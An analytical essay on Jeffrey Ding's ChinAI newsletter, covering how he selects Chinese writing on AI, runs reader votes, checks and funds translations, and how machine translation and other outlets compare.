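# How the ChinAI Newsletter chooses, translates and annotates Chinese writing on AI

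## What ChinAI is and why it translates

ChinAI is an English-language newsletter about artificial intelligence in China. Its author, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, picks a Chinese article, report or essay, translates it, and sends the translation to subscribers with his comments. His sources range from government departments and think tanks to newspapers and "self-media", the Chinese term for channels that individuals run. He started the newsletter in the spring of 2018 and calls it "(sometimes) weekly". The archive page of Ding's *ChinAI Newsletter* lists twelve issues for the thirteen weeks from 9 March to 1 June 2026. Issue #372 went out on 24 August 2026.

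### Jeffrey Ding and the origin of the newsletter

Ding was born in Shanghai and moved at age three to Iowa City, where his parents had come for graduate school. In McKinsey Global Institute's *Forward Thinking on China and artificial intelligence with Jeffrey Ding*, a podcast interview from shortly before the newsletter's third anniversary, he recalled keeping up his Chinese in a basement classroom for three hours every weekend. He later majored in Chinese at the University of Iowa, then went to Oxford as a Rhodes scholar and took a master's degree and a doctorate in international relations. In 2019 he testified before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress. The commission listed him that year as China lead at Oxford's Center for the Governance of AI, with earlier work at the US State Department and the Hong Kong Legislative Council. He held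 fellowships at Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation before and after finishing his doctorate, and is now an assistant professor at George Washington University.

Ding studies how new technologies shift power between countries, and one of his conclusions appears often in the newsletter. In *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*, a June 2023 interview with the magazine *Asterisk*, he argued that observers give too much weight to a country's ability to invent things and too little to its ability to spread inventions through the whole economy. By his measures, China did far better at inventing things than at spreading them.

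ChinAI grew out of an internship. While Ding was a master's student, the newly founded governance centre at Oxford was looking for interns interested in AI policy, preferably ones who knew Chinese. He got in and began a report on China's AI development. During his research, he kept finding Chinese texts that few Western analysts had digested. One was a 500-page book on China's AI strategy, written jointly by Tencent, the company behind the WeChat app, and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under China's industry ministry. Ding translated parts of it and emailed them to colleagues. The response was good, so he carried on with a weekly email, which eventually became a newsletter.

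Anyone could buy the book, in which a leading technology company and a government-affiliated think tank set out their view of national strategy. But it was long and in Chinese, which was enough to keep most foreign specialists from reading it, including people whose job was to understand Chinese AI policy.

### An ordinary issue and its readers

An ordinary issue opens with a greeting, a link to the archive and an appeal for subscriptions. The feature translation comes next. It covers the one Chinese text, or occasionally two, that Ding builds the issue around. He explains where the text comes from, picks out the main points with quoted passages, and links to a translation document, a shared Google Doc with the longer or full English text. Many issues close with about four recommended readings, which Ding calls Four to Forward.

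*China's Overhyped Embodied AI Sector* (Ding, 2026) uses this layout to present an investigation of robot makers by the Chinese business outlet *LatePost*. The main exception is Around the Horn, a recurring issue that previews ten articles and lets readers vote on the next translation. Payment is voluntary, and everyone receives the same content.

ChinAI's readership grew quickly in its first year and then by roughly 2,000 a year. USCC reported more than 4,000 subscribers in 2019, about a year after the newsletter started. Ding announced in issue #184, at the four-year mark in 2022, that it had passed 10,000. When he testified again in February 2023, USCC reported more than 12,000 subscribers and said they included the field's leading policymakers, scholars and journalists. For comparison, ChinaTalk, a broader newsletter that covers US-China relations as well as technology, reported 50,000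 subscribers around the start of 2025, after eight years.

It is hard to tell from these totals how many people read a given translation to the end. Ding has also been ambivalent about growth. He chooses subjects that he says do not attract the masses, and in the 2022 issue he wrote that newsletters dominated by a single voice, often a male one, can do harm if they get too big. He said he wanted more diverse perspectives on Chinese AI, and a very successful ChinAI could work against that.

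### The argument for translating

Ding states his purpose most briefly in ChinAI's *Around the Horn (21st episode)*, where he says that people who want to learn more about China should read what smart Chinese people are reading and writing. This advice depends on an argument with several steps, some better supported than others.

In April 2019 TechNode, a site that covers Chinese technology, republished a review in which Ding drew five lessons from his first year of translating. The first was that Chinese outlets translate major English-language AI news "within a day or two" and publish their own analysis of it. His examples were a report on the malicious use of AI, any breakthrough by DeepMind or OpenAI, and an opinion piece by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. He attributed this speed to China's large and highly competitive science and technology press. He judged that several of the outlets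 he translated from, such as Leiphone and jiqizhixin, were outpacing their Western counterparts in content and scale.

Much less AI writing passes from Chinese to English readers than the reverse. Michael Chui, who interviewed Ding for McKinsey Global Institute, noted that many Chinese AI developers read and even co-author English-language papers, while very few Western practitioners can keep up with Chinese-language work. His co-host compared the situation to a one-way mirror. Ding calls it a language asymmetry, because Chinese readers can follow the whole field while English readers follow roughly the half that is in English.

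Ding accepts that foreign correspondents and China specialists contribute a good deal through reporting on the ground and long background knowledge. But in *ChinAI Newsletter*, the podcast of narrated issues, he describes his own approach as a bet that on many questions "the people with the most knowledge and insight are Chinese people themselves", and that they are sharing it in Chinese. If he is right, and if English readers rarely see this writing, then translating it adds knowledge that reporting from outside will tend to miss.

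Ding's claim about news rests on examples from a year of heavy reading, and he offered no count of articles in either direction. It is still plausible, and others in the field have had the same impression. Around the start of 2025, ChinaTalk estimated that "maybe three people" were writing full time in English on China's AI industry, and asked readers to imagine learning about OpenAI, Google and Nvidia from so few writers. That number was a guess, and it appeared in a post about ChinaTalk's own plans, which a shortage of writers helped to justify.

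The asymmetry has also narrowed since 2019, at least for news and official documents. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) now translates Chinese policy texts. ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026), a selection from a service that tracks Chinese writing on technology, includes CSET translations of a draft policy on training data and a plan for AI in schools. Software now does part of the work too. An AI agent drafted most of Peng's digest *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (2026), which he then checked and edited. He had tracked 132 stories, 68 of them in Chinese, for an October week he called quiet because of a national holiday.

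An English reader can therefore learn within days that a Chinese company is raising money or has released a model. But a digest entry of a few lines has no room for the interviews and reasoning in the long Chinese articles that Ding mostly translates. The case for ChinAI now depends less on delivering news quickly and more on the bet about who has the knowledge.

That bet is safest on technical and commercial matters, where Chinese engineers, investors and trade journalists have access that few foreigners get. It also holds up on questions about what Chinese people think. Another lesson in the 2019 review was that Chinese people care about privacy, and Ding called the contrary view dehumanizing. He has since translated reports by the Nandu Personal Information Protection Research Center, which surveyed thousands of Chinese adults and found that a very large majority opposed the sharing of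 facial data. He has also translated Lao Dongyan, a Tsinghua University professor who criticized facial recognition in the Beijing metro. These translations give foreign readers evidence against the claim that the Chinese public is indifferent to privacy.

The bet is weaker where people know things that they cannot publish. Ding pointed out in the *Asterisk* interview that the Chinese government holds internet companies responsible for keeping politically sensitive material off their services, and that academics may be better protected than others when they say certain things. What appears in Chinese is therefore only part of what Chinese experts know, and the missing part is more likely to be politically sensitive. Ding's claim allows for this, since he claims an advantage on "many" issues, not all.

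### A test case: Li Guofei on Tencent

Ding's second lesson in the 2019 review was that Western observers consistently overrate Chinese AI. He blamed this partly on sensational media and interest groups, and partly on a poor understanding of the technical work inside Chinese companies. Headlines at the time were about China's AI giants, which, according to one he quoted, were spending more on AI than Silicon Valley. He wrote that few people had looked closely at what a company like Tencent was actually doing.

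Li Guofei, whom Ding describes as a widely respected thinker in China's investment community, interviewed Tencent insiders and wrote an essay in Chinese on what he had learned. He reported that the company's algorithms still gave "a very imprecise profile of users" because its customer data was scattered across departments, which treated it as their private property. For instance, the algorithms that placed advertisements in WeChat belonged to a department outside the WeChat team that had no access to that team's data. Li added that "pitifully few" engineers worked only on improving algorithms.

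An advertising algorithm predicts what a user will respond to from a record of what the user has done before. If another department holds most of that record, the prediction will be poor, however much data the company owns in total. Li found that a company can hold exactly the right data and still fail to get it to the team that needs it. This weakens a popular argument of those years, that data is the new oil and that China has the edge in AI because it has the most people and so the most data. Ding's usual reply to that argument, which he gave in the McKinsey interview, is that data is useful only for particular applications, so having the most mobile phone users does not help with self-driving cars.

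On this evidence, the translation did add something. Readers could not have seen the problem from a spending total, and Li described a specific mechanism that other people could check with their own sources. A foreign correspondent with good contacts at Tencent might have found the same thing, but Li had already done the interviews, and English readers needed only a translation to learn the results.

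The essay does not refute the headline, however. A company can spend heavily on AI and organise its data badly, and nothing in Li's account bears on whether the spending figures were correct. He undermined the inference from large budgets to strong technology, but only for one company at one time, and his account is no guide to Tencent today. Nor did he offer a comparison, at least in the parts that Ding reports. Departments in American companies may guard their data just as closely, in which case scattered data would be a feature of large firms and weak evidence about China's position relative to the United States. "Pitifully few" is a judgment given without a number, and insiders who complain about other departments may have their own motives.

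In a second Chinese text from the same review, a writer for Huxiu, a technology news and commentary platform, argued that of China's four technology giants, Baidu and Huawei were "really doing AI" but Alibaba and Tencent were not. The writer complained that the industry had become top-heavy, with few companies making the chips and deep learning frameworks (the basic software for building AI models) on which everything else depends. This gives some support to Li's low opinion of Tencent, but it concerns a different weakness and so does not confirm what he wrote about the data.

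Two articles are thin evidence for a claim about what Western observers "consistently" get wrong. Ding chose them from a very large supply of Chinese writing, and they fit a view he still held in 2023, when he named overestimation as the number one misconception about Chinese AI. A translator with the opposite view could presumably have found Chinese articles that praised Tencent's technology. How much a reader can learn about Chinese AI from ChinAI therefore depends heavily on how Ding decides what to translate.

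## Choosing what to translate

Ding reads a lot of Chinese writing each week and chooses what interests him, without a fixed formula. About every two months, he lets his readers vote on a shortlist.

### Where the articles come from

Most candidates come from Chinese technology media. Leiphone, a science and technology portal with a focus on AI, appears often, as do two similar outlets, QbitAI and jiqizhixin (known in English as Synced). CAICT is another regular source, and in ChinAI #184 Ding promised that "an informative white paper will always find a home here".

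Ding finds much of this material on WeChat public accounts, the channels through which media companies, agencies and individuals publish on the app. Nine of the ten Chinese articles he linked to in the October 2025 Around the Horn issue were on WeChat. In issue #184 he singled out one of his favorite accounts, Caijing ELaw, which covers internet governance and belongs to *Caijing*, a business magazine known for critical investigations. He built that issue around the account's article on why programmers at big Chinese technology companies fear turning 35.

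Ding also finds material through other people's recommendations. A friend sent him the essay that filled issue #14. In ChinAI's *The AI Deflation of China's Tech Giants*, Ding recommended Shengyu Wang's guide to Chinese-language political analysis, which lists WeChat accounts and ten Twitter accounts. He also picked out a podcast from the guide that he wanted to try.

### What Ding looks for

Ding said in the McKinsey Global Institute interview that he translates an article, white paper or blog post on AI that he "really enjoyed reading that week". In #184 he added that he prefers "slow news" and "unsexy" topics.

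He did not define slow news there, but his choices suggest he means subjects that will still matter after the week's headlines have gone. In March 2026 Ding returned to a subject from issue #10 (May 2018) with a 10,000-character article on a possible Chinese counterpart to the American data-analysis company Palantir. His four favorite issues of the year before #184 were about memes on AI failures, a badly specified AI "wolf" that would not play its game, an online group opposed to dependence on technology, and a white paper on computing power, rather than product launches or funding rounds.

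His standard example of an unsexy subject is knife-making. He told McKinsey Global Institute about an article on Shuzhilian, a data-services company in Chengdu that he doubted any listener had heard of. The article, from jiqizhineng, one of his favorite platforms, described the production line for ordinary knives and explained how computer vision could improve quality inspection. The software identifies the type, location and size of any defect, which speeds up the line. Leading Chinese companies had a defect rate of about 1 percent, compared with as little as 0.2 or 0.3 percent for similar products in Germany, South Korea and Switzerland.

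Ding said such a story would never make the front page of the *Wall Street Journal* but was just as important as facial recognition. His reason comes from his research. If a country gains most from AI by spreading it through ordinary industries, knife factories are a good place to look. Someone who thinks a few leading laboratories will decide the outcome would choose different articles. As Ding recounts it, the knife article is limited evidence of adoption, because it was about what machine inspection could do, and he gave no figures for how many factories had installed it or how far their defect rates had fallen.

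Importance can outweigh either preference. In *The Bostrom of China?* (issue #14, June 2018), Ding wrote that he devotes a full issue to a translation when he thinks it is particularly important. That issue was devoted to a long essay by Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. The issue's title refers to Nick Bostrom, the philosopher best known for his book on superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people.

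Zhao's near-term worries were a paradox about self-driving cars, unemployment, AI weapons, and people's alienation from one another. In the long term, he regarded superintelligence as a threat to human existence, and he set out conditions for making it safe. Energy would have to be practically limitless, so that people and machines did not compete for it. An AI system that tried to modify its own programming should destroy itself. He also called for a new kind of politics, based on his idea of *tianxia*, or "all under heaven".

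Ding had never heard of Zhao, so he asked a professor of political philosophy about Zhao's standing in China. She said that Zhao was very influential and that she often read him. This check was quick but sensible for a translator working outside his own field, and Ding described it to his readers. He used the essay to attack the "fiction" that nobody in China was discussing AI ethics. One serious essay is enough to refute that claim, but it can't show how many people in China shared Zhao's concerns, and a prominent philosopher may well be unusual.

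### How Around the Horn works

Around the Horn, named after a sports show on the American channel ESPN, lets readers choose some of the features, and Ding chooses the rest himself. The 16th edition was issue #283 and the 27th was #376, an average of one every eight or nine issues.

The 21st edition, ChinAI #326, came out in early September 2025. Ding scanned his sources and picked ten articles, "all published within the past week or so". He gave each an English title linked to the Chinese original, a summary of two or three sentences, and usually a note on who had published it. Readers then voted for the next feature translation by sending an article's number in an email reply or a comment on the post. Votes from paying subscribers counted "a little more". Ding told readers that any of the ten would have made a great feature.

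| No. | Article | Source | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whether Tencent's office app WeCom can cure companies' "AI anxiety" | Leiphone, technology media | AI at work |
| 2 | Profile of Luo Weiwei, whose company supplies power technology to Nvidia | QbitAI, technology media | Hardware |
| 3 | The truth about AI start-ups, from twelve interviews | TMTpost's venture-capital channel, via IT Juzi, business media | Start-ups |
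| 4 | A stray Chinese character in the output of DeepSeek V3.1 | jiqizhixin, technology media | Technical fault |
| 5 | Report on the data-labeling industry | CAICT, state think tank | Data |
| 6 | Guidebook to building high-quality datasets | CAICT, state think tank | Data |
| 7 | History of high-performance computing through the career of Zheng Weimin | AI Tech Talk, technology media | Hardware |
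| 8 | Field tests of facial recognition in photo services at tourist sites | Nandu's personal-information research center | Privacy |
| 9 | Reading of the government's "AI Plus" plan | jiqizhixin, technology media | National policy |
| 10 | An ice factory during a heatwave | Perpetual Light Studio, long-form journalism | Daily life |

Six of the ten pieces come from technology and business media, and two come from a government think tank. The piece about an ice factory has nothing to do with AI, at least in Ding's summary, and he seems to have included it because he found the angle fascinating.

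Number 9 became the next feature. Issue #327, on 8 September, linked to a translation of Synced's *The Nation Sets the Tone for "AI Plus"* (2025), which jiqizhixin had published on 27 August. The article explains a plan by the State Council, China's cabinet, to spread AI through the economy and society. Under the plan, the use of smart devices and AI agents should exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, with a "smart society" to follow by 2035.

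Much of the article restates the plan approvingly, and its main argument for the 2030 target is weak. The article cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, that the capabilities of AI agents double about every seven months, and concludes that once use reaches 70 percent, 90 percent is "likely to be a natural progression". But METR was measuring what agents can do, and the target concerns how widely people use them. Ding's own research is about this difference, and he titled that issue of the newsletter *Critiquing China's AI Plus Plan*.

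An article that lost the vote could still be translated. A week later, ChinAI's *The Cold Reality for Chinese AI Start-ups* included a contributor's translation of what appears to be article number 3.

ChinAI's *Around the Horn (26th episode)*, issue #365, followed the same rules in the summer of 2026 but drew on mostly different outlets. Its ten articles came from ten outlets, compared with eight the year before, and only Leiphone and CAICT appear in both lists. The new outlets included The Intellectual, which scientists founded to cover Chinese science, and *Beijing Cultural Review*, a platform for political and cultural thought.

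The subjects had changed too. In 2025 the closest thing to an article about an American company was the profile of Nvidia's supplier. In 2026 one article attacked the political power of American AI companies, another covered hidden code that Anthropic had used to identify Chinese users, and a third compared the rivalry between two Chinese companies, Zhipu and MiniMax, to the one between Anthropic and OpenAI. The newsletter still ran unglamorous material, such as a roundtable of companion-robot makers, an industry in which some products had return rates close to 30 percent.

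### How much the vote decides

The vote measures which of the summaries readers like best. Readers can open the Chinese original, with machine translation if they need it, but the previews are meant to let them choose without doing so. Ding's wording may also sway them. In #326 he wrote that one section of the dataset guidebook "intrigued" him, and in #365 he called CAICT's safety tests worth following closely.

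A good summary can also lead readers to an article that contains a serious error. When the start-up article appeared in English, a reader pointed out that the Chinese original put funding for Chinese AI in the first half of 2025 at 597 billion yuan, or $82 billion. CB Insights, the research firm it cited, had reported $1.9 billion. Nobody could have spotted the error from the preview, which gave the number of interviews and mentioned a developer with tens of thousands of users and fewer than ten paying subscribers.

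With ten candidates, an article could win with little more than a tenth of the votes, and similar articles can take votes from each other. The two CAICT reports on data in #326 were probably competing for the same readers. One reader commented that they were interested in "4, 5, or 6", which includes both reports. Across #326 and #365, three of the four readers who voted in the comments named more than one article. In his rules, Ding does not explain how he counts such votes or how much extra weight a paying reader gets. Votes by email go only to Ding, so outsiders cannot check the result. The result matters little, though, since he would be happy to translate any of the ten.

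A bigger problem is that readers may not share his taste for unsexy subjects. In ChinAI's *Runaway Tech Capital AI vs. Socialist Open-Source AI?*, Ding reported the most lopsided win in almost twenty rounds, for a *Beijing Cultural Review* article on how the West misjudges Chinese AI and how this distorts global competition. In October 2026 he announced another winner from the same publication, an essay on American dominance in data centers. Along with the AI Plus plan, that makes three winners about national strategy or rivalry with the United States.

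English readers already had other sources on the AI Plus plan. In #327, Ding linked to analyses of it by the newsletter Geopolitechs and the research firm Trivium China. The data-labeling report probably contained more that they could not find elsewhere. However, three winners out of more than twenty are too few to prove a pattern, and other rounds seem to have gone differently. The issues right after the October 2025 and March 2026 lists covered a university's humanities program and CAICT's safety evaluations.

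The one-week window leaves some room for slow news, because a new article can have an old subject, as with the history of high-performance computing in #326. But it excludes good writing that Ding comes across late, and he has not always kept to it. The data center essay that won in October 2026 dated from 2024.

Censorship and publicity affect what writing is available for Ding to choose from. In November 2025 Ding recommended an article about the Chinese internet regulator's campaign against "malicious" negativity online, during which three popular influencers were banned. Such pressure probably removes more gloomy than cheerful writing. Companies also want good coverage, and a friendly profile of a founder is easier to get than an account of a failed product.

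Ding is aware of some of this. In #365, when previewing a Leiphone article, he dismissed as misinformation the reports that DeepSeek and Zhipu had trained their latest models entirely on Chinese chips. The newsletter also includes critical writing, including the start-up interviews and the facial recognition tests in #326. Ding believes that foreigners overrate Chinese AI, and if this leads him to choose more skeptical articles, it may offset some of the optimism in his sources. But nobody can tell by how much, because he does not publish a list of the articles he read and turned down.

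Ding's source notes help readers judge the pieces he chose. He identifies CAICT as part of a government ministry's network, for example, and sometimes admits what he does not know. In #365 he admitted that he had followed one outlet, Shuzi Lichang, since 2021 without browsing it closely, and added that the article's author was a former deputy editor at *The Beijing News*. The notes are short, however, and readers cannot tell from an outlet's ownership whether a company arranged a particular story.

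Ding still chooses the ten articles on the shortlist alone. Readers can email him suggestions, but the rules give them no way to add an article themselves. This seems at odds with his warning in #184 about newsletters dominated by a single voice. His wide range of outlets partly offsets the problem, since he translates many people who disagree with one another and sometimes with him. The vote helps less, because readers can choose only among articles he already likes.

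### Comparison with ETO Scout

Scout, a tool from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown, offers short English summaries of Chinese articles on science and technology. ETO's *Introducing Scout* names ChinAI among the English-language outlets whose work Scout builds on. Ding may also use Scout, since the links in *Around the Horn (16th edition)* include one labeled "Scout".

ETO's *Documentation* for Scout lists twelve Chinese sources, plus selections from what CSET analysts are currently reading. ChinAI also uses several of these sources, including Leiphone, CAICT and AI Tech Talk. Others are more official, such as the science ministry's newspaper and the website of the agency that oversees the defense industry. Scout's editors reject general explainers, summaries of foreign news that add nothing about China, and anything too vague or repetitive to teach English readers much.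 A machine learning model drafts the summaries, an editor checks them against the originals, and a second editor reviews them before publication.

ETO's editors also choose a few favorites by a process they call informal and subjective, and Ding might describe his own the same way. Their picks can be as unglamorous as his. *Xi speaks on AI* (2025) covers a Politburo study session, an oil company's use of AI to monitor drilling equipment, and a chip industry insider's lament about price wars.

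Scout's gaps are easier to see because its editors watch a fixed list of outlets that users know, and ETO warns against treating the selection as representative of Chinese writing on technology. Ding's readers have to work out his range from the issues, but he is free to follow a friend's tip about a philosopher or put an article about an ice factory on the ballot. Scout only summarizes articles and refers users to the original or a machine translation, whereas Ding usually translates the whole article.

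## Translating, checking and paying for the work

When a Chinese article is too long for an email, Ding puts selected passages in the email and the full translation in a separate document. Issue #184 introduces five people from the article on programmers over 35, with a few lines on each, and then links to the "FULL TRANSLATION". A 2023 issue on how researchers at Alibaba and CAICT compared approaches to AI governance is about two pages long, while its full translation is about ten.

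### The translation document

Ding usually translates articles and essays in full, and very long reports in part. For example, he translated only parts of a 2023 CAICT report on governing large AI models and of the book by Tencent and CAICT. When an issue has two features, he may put both in one document, as he did in #61, or link to a separate document for each, as he did in an April 2026 issue on DeepSeek's V4 model.

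He also avoids repeating other people's work. In March 2025, when he covered China's rules on labeling AI-generated content, he linked to an English version on China Law Translate, a site that specializes in Chinese legal texts. His own translation covered how 23 Chinese platforms were putting the rules into practice.

Readers can help correct the translations. In *Companies involved in expanding China's public security apparatus in Xinjiang* (issue #11, 2018), Ding thanked everyone who was commenting on them and said he hoped to build a community. Readers can mark the exact sentence that is wrong in a shared document, and Ding can fix it after the email has gone out. But this only works if someone who knows Chinese or the subject reads the document closely.

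Ding makes his translations easier to check by putting important Chinese terms next to his English. Issue #11 was about two companies promoting their technology in Xinjiang, the facial recognition company Megvii and the chipmaker Bitmain. Articles about both companies used the phrase 长治久安, which Ding translated as "long-term peace and stability". Because he printed the Chinese, readers could see that the articles shared a set phrase, and those who knew Chinese could judge his translation. In #184 he explained that 大厂, the usual term for a big technology company, also means "big factory". A sociologist in that issue compared programmers to workers on an assembly line, and translating the term only as "big tech company" would have hidden the connection.

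### How Ding checked issue #61

Ding described his checks in unusual detail in issue #61, *A Backlash to Social Credit Blacklists?* (August 2019). The issue covered China's social credit system, a loose group of government schemes for recording and punishing misconduct. Authorities in Shandong province had blacklisted a teacher for beating pupils with textbooks, and a commentator in the *Qianjiang Evening News* used the case to argue against extending social credit to every social problem.

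Ding learned of the article from the American Mandarin Society's newsletter. He translated it with Ryan Soh, a first-time contributor who followed the stock market and had studied Chinese at Tsinghua University. Two specialists then looked at the translation. Shazeda Ahmed, a doctoral student at Berkeley, clarified technical terms and did what Ding called a "sanity check" on his analysis. Jeremy Daum, a fellow at Yale Law School's China center who created China Law Translate, directed Ding and Soh to a second article, from the news outlet *The Paper*. That article had more detail on how the blacklists worked, so they translated it too.

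The hardest term was 信用体系, or "credit system". It could refer to the national or provincial social credit systems, which help enforce administrative law. It could also mean the central bank's system for evaluating people's credit information, or the courts' blacklists of people they consider untrustworthy. "Credit system" is a correct translation in each case, but it leaves an English reader unsure whether the teacher had broken an administrative rule, might be refused a loan, or had defied a court.

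The commentator was confused too, so a better English word would not have solved this. He asked what kind of mess would result if administrative offenses damaged a person's creditworthiness. Ahmed told Ding that Chinese legal scholars broadly agreed that social credit was meant to be a tool of administrative law. Ding therefore kept the commentator's question and explained the different systems in the email. The article from *The Paper* also helped readers tell them apart.

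Ahmed also told Ding that she had seen a few vague policy references to using big data and AI in the credit system, but that the applications she had come across were "limited and fragmented". This information was in neither article, and it supported Ding's observation that neither mentioned a computer calculating anyone's score. A bilingual editor without Ahmed's research experience could not have added it.

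The reviewers were well placed to catch mistakes about law and terminology, but they may have been less useful as critics of Ding's main argument that Westerners project their own hopes and fears about technology onto China. Ding linked to a discussion of this idea that drew on work by both Ahmed and Daum, so they probably agreed with him already.

Two translators and two specialists are a lot of people for a newspaper commentary. Ding said at the time that he was trying to find people to play an "editing role" in every issue, but he named no outside reviewer for the features in issues #73, #184 and #258. In #184 he thanked Zixian Ma for help with the difficult technical passages in the earlier issue about the AI "wolf". Ding may have received other help without mentioning it, and three issues are a small sample, but a named editor did not become a fixed part of the newsletter.

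### Why Ding turned to contributors

In ChinAI issue #73, *Dispatch from the Beijing Academy of AI Conference (BAAI) 2019* (2019), Ding wrote that severe neck pain in 2018 had made him realize he could no longer "churn out 10,000 word translations every week". He needed other people to do some of the work and paid them with part of the subscription income.

The feature in #73 was a contributor's report on the first global conference of the Beijing Academy of AI, a research institute that the city government and a local district had set up a year earlier. The contributor, one of 1,500 people who had just attended the conference, asked to remain anonymous. The translation document was loosely described as a "full translation" but combined the contributor's notes with extracts from speeches and translated slides.

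Ding normally works from published texts, but the contributor could report what officials and researchers said in the room. The academy's dean, Huang Tiejun, discussed a plan to support 300 AI scholars over three years with about $71,000 a year. He complained that even the youngest scholar so far was not young enough, since Turing and Gödel made their breakthroughs at 24. The contributor also noted that Peng Cheng Laboratory, a government-backed institute in Shenzhen, presented its new code-sharing site largely as protection in case the United States cut off access to GitHub.

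The contributor doubted that the Shenzhen laboratory's projects would achieve much, because researchers like to use the same software frameworks as their collaborators. This makes it hard for new frameworks to displace established ones. The contributor took this argument from an article by Helen Toner and Lorand Laskai and applied it to code-sharing sites. Readers could assess the reasoning without knowing who had written it.

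Readers could not assess the notes in the same way. Ding did not say whether the contributor worked for the academy, a competitor, a foreign government or none of these, and he did not explain the anonymity. Inventing a speech would have been risky with so many witnesses, and Ding checked one of the dean's claims against a research paper. But readers could not tell what the contributor had missed or left out, and a selective report could mislead them about the conference even if every quotation was accurate.

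Other contributions are much easier to check. For issue #262 in 2024, Saad Siddiqui compared two versions of a proposal by Chinese legal experts for a national AI law. Both versions were public, so a reader who knew Chinese could confirm each change. Ding linked to that issue again in the newsletter's seventh-anniversary post in March 2025.

### Who pays

Ding calls his voluntary subscriptions a "Guardian/Wikipedia-style tipping model". More than 100 people were paying when he published issue #73 in late 2019. By #184, in 2022, ChinAI had more than 180 paying subscribers out of just over 10,000, or a little under 2 percent. Total readership had more than doubled since the middle of 2019, so the number of paying readers had probably grown no faster than total readership. In 2024 Ding reported "a bit of a lull" in paid subscriptions.

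Paying subscribers have had two small privileges. In #73 Ding offered them a "library" document that grouped all the translations by category. This saved them time, but the translations were already in the free archive. Their votes also count for more in Around the Horn.

A tipping model suits a newsletter meant to let English readers see what Chinese readers already can. A paywall would keep out most of the people Ding wants to reach, since about 98 percent of them were not paying in 2022. Tipping also lets him choose an obscure white paper without worrying whether it will sell subscriptions.

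The drawback is that this income depends on goodwill, and some of it pays contributors. Ding has an academic post, so he can continue if subscriptions fall, but he may have less to offer contributors. In his 2026 appeals he still gives their pay as a reason to subscribe but, as in #73, doesn't say how much a contributor earns for a translation. The "good chunk" of the fees he mentioned in 2019 could have been very little per article when about a hundred people were paying.

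### Machine translation

Good translation software would reduce both the labor and the cost. Ding discussed this possibility in ChinAI issue #258, *Is translation already dead in the AI era?* (2024). He translated an op-ed from FT Chinese, the *Financial Times*'s Chinese-language site, by a woman who had worked as an English-to-Chinese translator, the opposite direction from his own work.

She thought that ChatGPT's translations were no better than Google Translate's and often very rough, but she valued being able to discuss a problem with it. When she understood an English sentence but could not find a natural way to put it in Chinese, she used to phone her sister, who studies Chinese linguistics. Now she could ask ChatGPT instead, at any hour.

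Her best example of a machine's mistake came from an online argument. Someone insisted that growing up with two languages delays children's speech, and cited as proof the abstract of an academic paper, which said there was "limited evidence to suggest" that bilingual children develop speech more slowly. The person took this to mean that some evidence existed, although not much. The op-ed's author put the sentence into Google Translate and then ChatGPT, and both gave the same interpretation in Chinese.

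She argued that they were wrong. In academic English, she wrote, "limited evidence" means the evidence is too scarce and unreliable to support the conclusion. The software had translated each word correctly and produced a smooth Chinese sentence, but turned an expression of doubt into weak support. Someone who read only the Chinese would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

The example is less clear-cut than she suggested. Medical researchers often grade evidence as strong, moderate or limited, where "limited" means that some weak evidence exists. The machine translations gave one possible reading of an ambiguous phrase, and a reader would need the rest of the paper to know whether it was correct. A human translator could have made the same choice, but could at least have looked up the paper or left a note.

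Her other test was a poem. She asked ChatGPT for a word meaning "imitation" or "repetition" that rhymed with *yin*. None of its first six suggestions rhymed. It then offered seven more, each with the right sound or the right meaning but not both, so she rearranged the rhymes herself. She expected the best human translators to become a luxury service, like chefs at three-star restaurants, while others would have to combine translation with other skills. Ding replied that ChinAI was more like the noodle soup at a "hole-in-the-wall shop" that the locals love. He did not say whether he used ChatGPT or similar tools for his own translations.

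The op-ed describes what the tools of that period could do. Current AI models are far more capable and would probably handle both of her tests. The division of labor has also changed. She wrote the translation and consulted the software, whereas Peng's AI agent drafts the weekly digest for his newsletter, Recode China AI, and he edits it. In October 2026, the digest's item on DeepSeek's fundraising combined English-language reports of at least $12 billion with Chinese reports of a round on the scale of 100 billion yuan.

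Peng tells readers at the top of the digest how he and the agent produced it, but not how many errors he had to correct. His items are only a few sentences long, so an editor can compare each one with its sources. Checking a 10,000-word essay is harder, because a fluent draft gives few clues about where the errors are. Ding no longer needs to type out 10,000 words a week to publish a long translation, but he would still need someone like Ahmed to tell him how officials were actually using a credit system if nobody had published that information.

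### Translations by a reader

A user of LessWrong, an online forum where AI is a common topic, has also used Ding's lists at least three times to find articles to translate. One of the articles, QbitAI's *In the Age of AI Don't Look for Unicorns* (2025), proposes judging an AI business by whether it uses a billion tokens a day. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a language model processes. Ding seems to have translated the same article for issue #299, whose web address contains the words "the true unicorns 1 billion".

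The LessWrong version is readable and made a long article available in English for free, but it has mistakes that a second reader might have caught. The translator calls one company both Zuoyebang, its Chinese name in Roman letters, and Homework Helper, a translation of that name. "Button AI" is almost certainly Coze, a ByteDance product whose Chinese name means "button", and an English reader who searched for Button AI would have trouble finding it. The main text has ByteDance's Doubao models processing more than 4 trillion tokens a day, which contradicts a caption that gives 4 trillion as the total since their release.

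The word "words" in the translation affects one of the article's calculations. QbitAI estimates that each user of Zhumengdao, an AI companion app, writes about 4,000 "words" a day and receives 8,000 to 12,000 in reply. It concludes that the app's 100,000 daily users consume over a billion tokens. The original Chinese figures were almost certainly in characters. At QbitAI's own rate of 0.6 tokens per character, the total is between 720 and 960 million, which is below a billion unless one also counts the earlier conversation that a model processes again before each reply. An English word takes about twice as many tokens as a Chinese character, so the total appears to exceed a billion in the translation.

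The same user translated Zhang's *AI Generated Fake News Is Taking Over My Family*, which Ding had previewed but not yet translated. The English version gives the start of the Los Angeles wildfires as 7 November 2024, two months too early. Without the Chinese text, a reader cannot tell whether Zhang or the translator made the mistake. A footnote describes Zhang Wenhong, whose likeness scammers had used to sell protein bars, as "a high ranking doctor in the CCP", the Chinese Communist Party. He is famous in China for his plain-spoken advice during the Covid-19 pandemic, which explains why scammers would use his likeness. The translator was more careful about the philosopher Walter Benjamin. Another footnote admits that the translator knows little philosophy and asks readers whether Zhang described Benjamin's ideas correctly.

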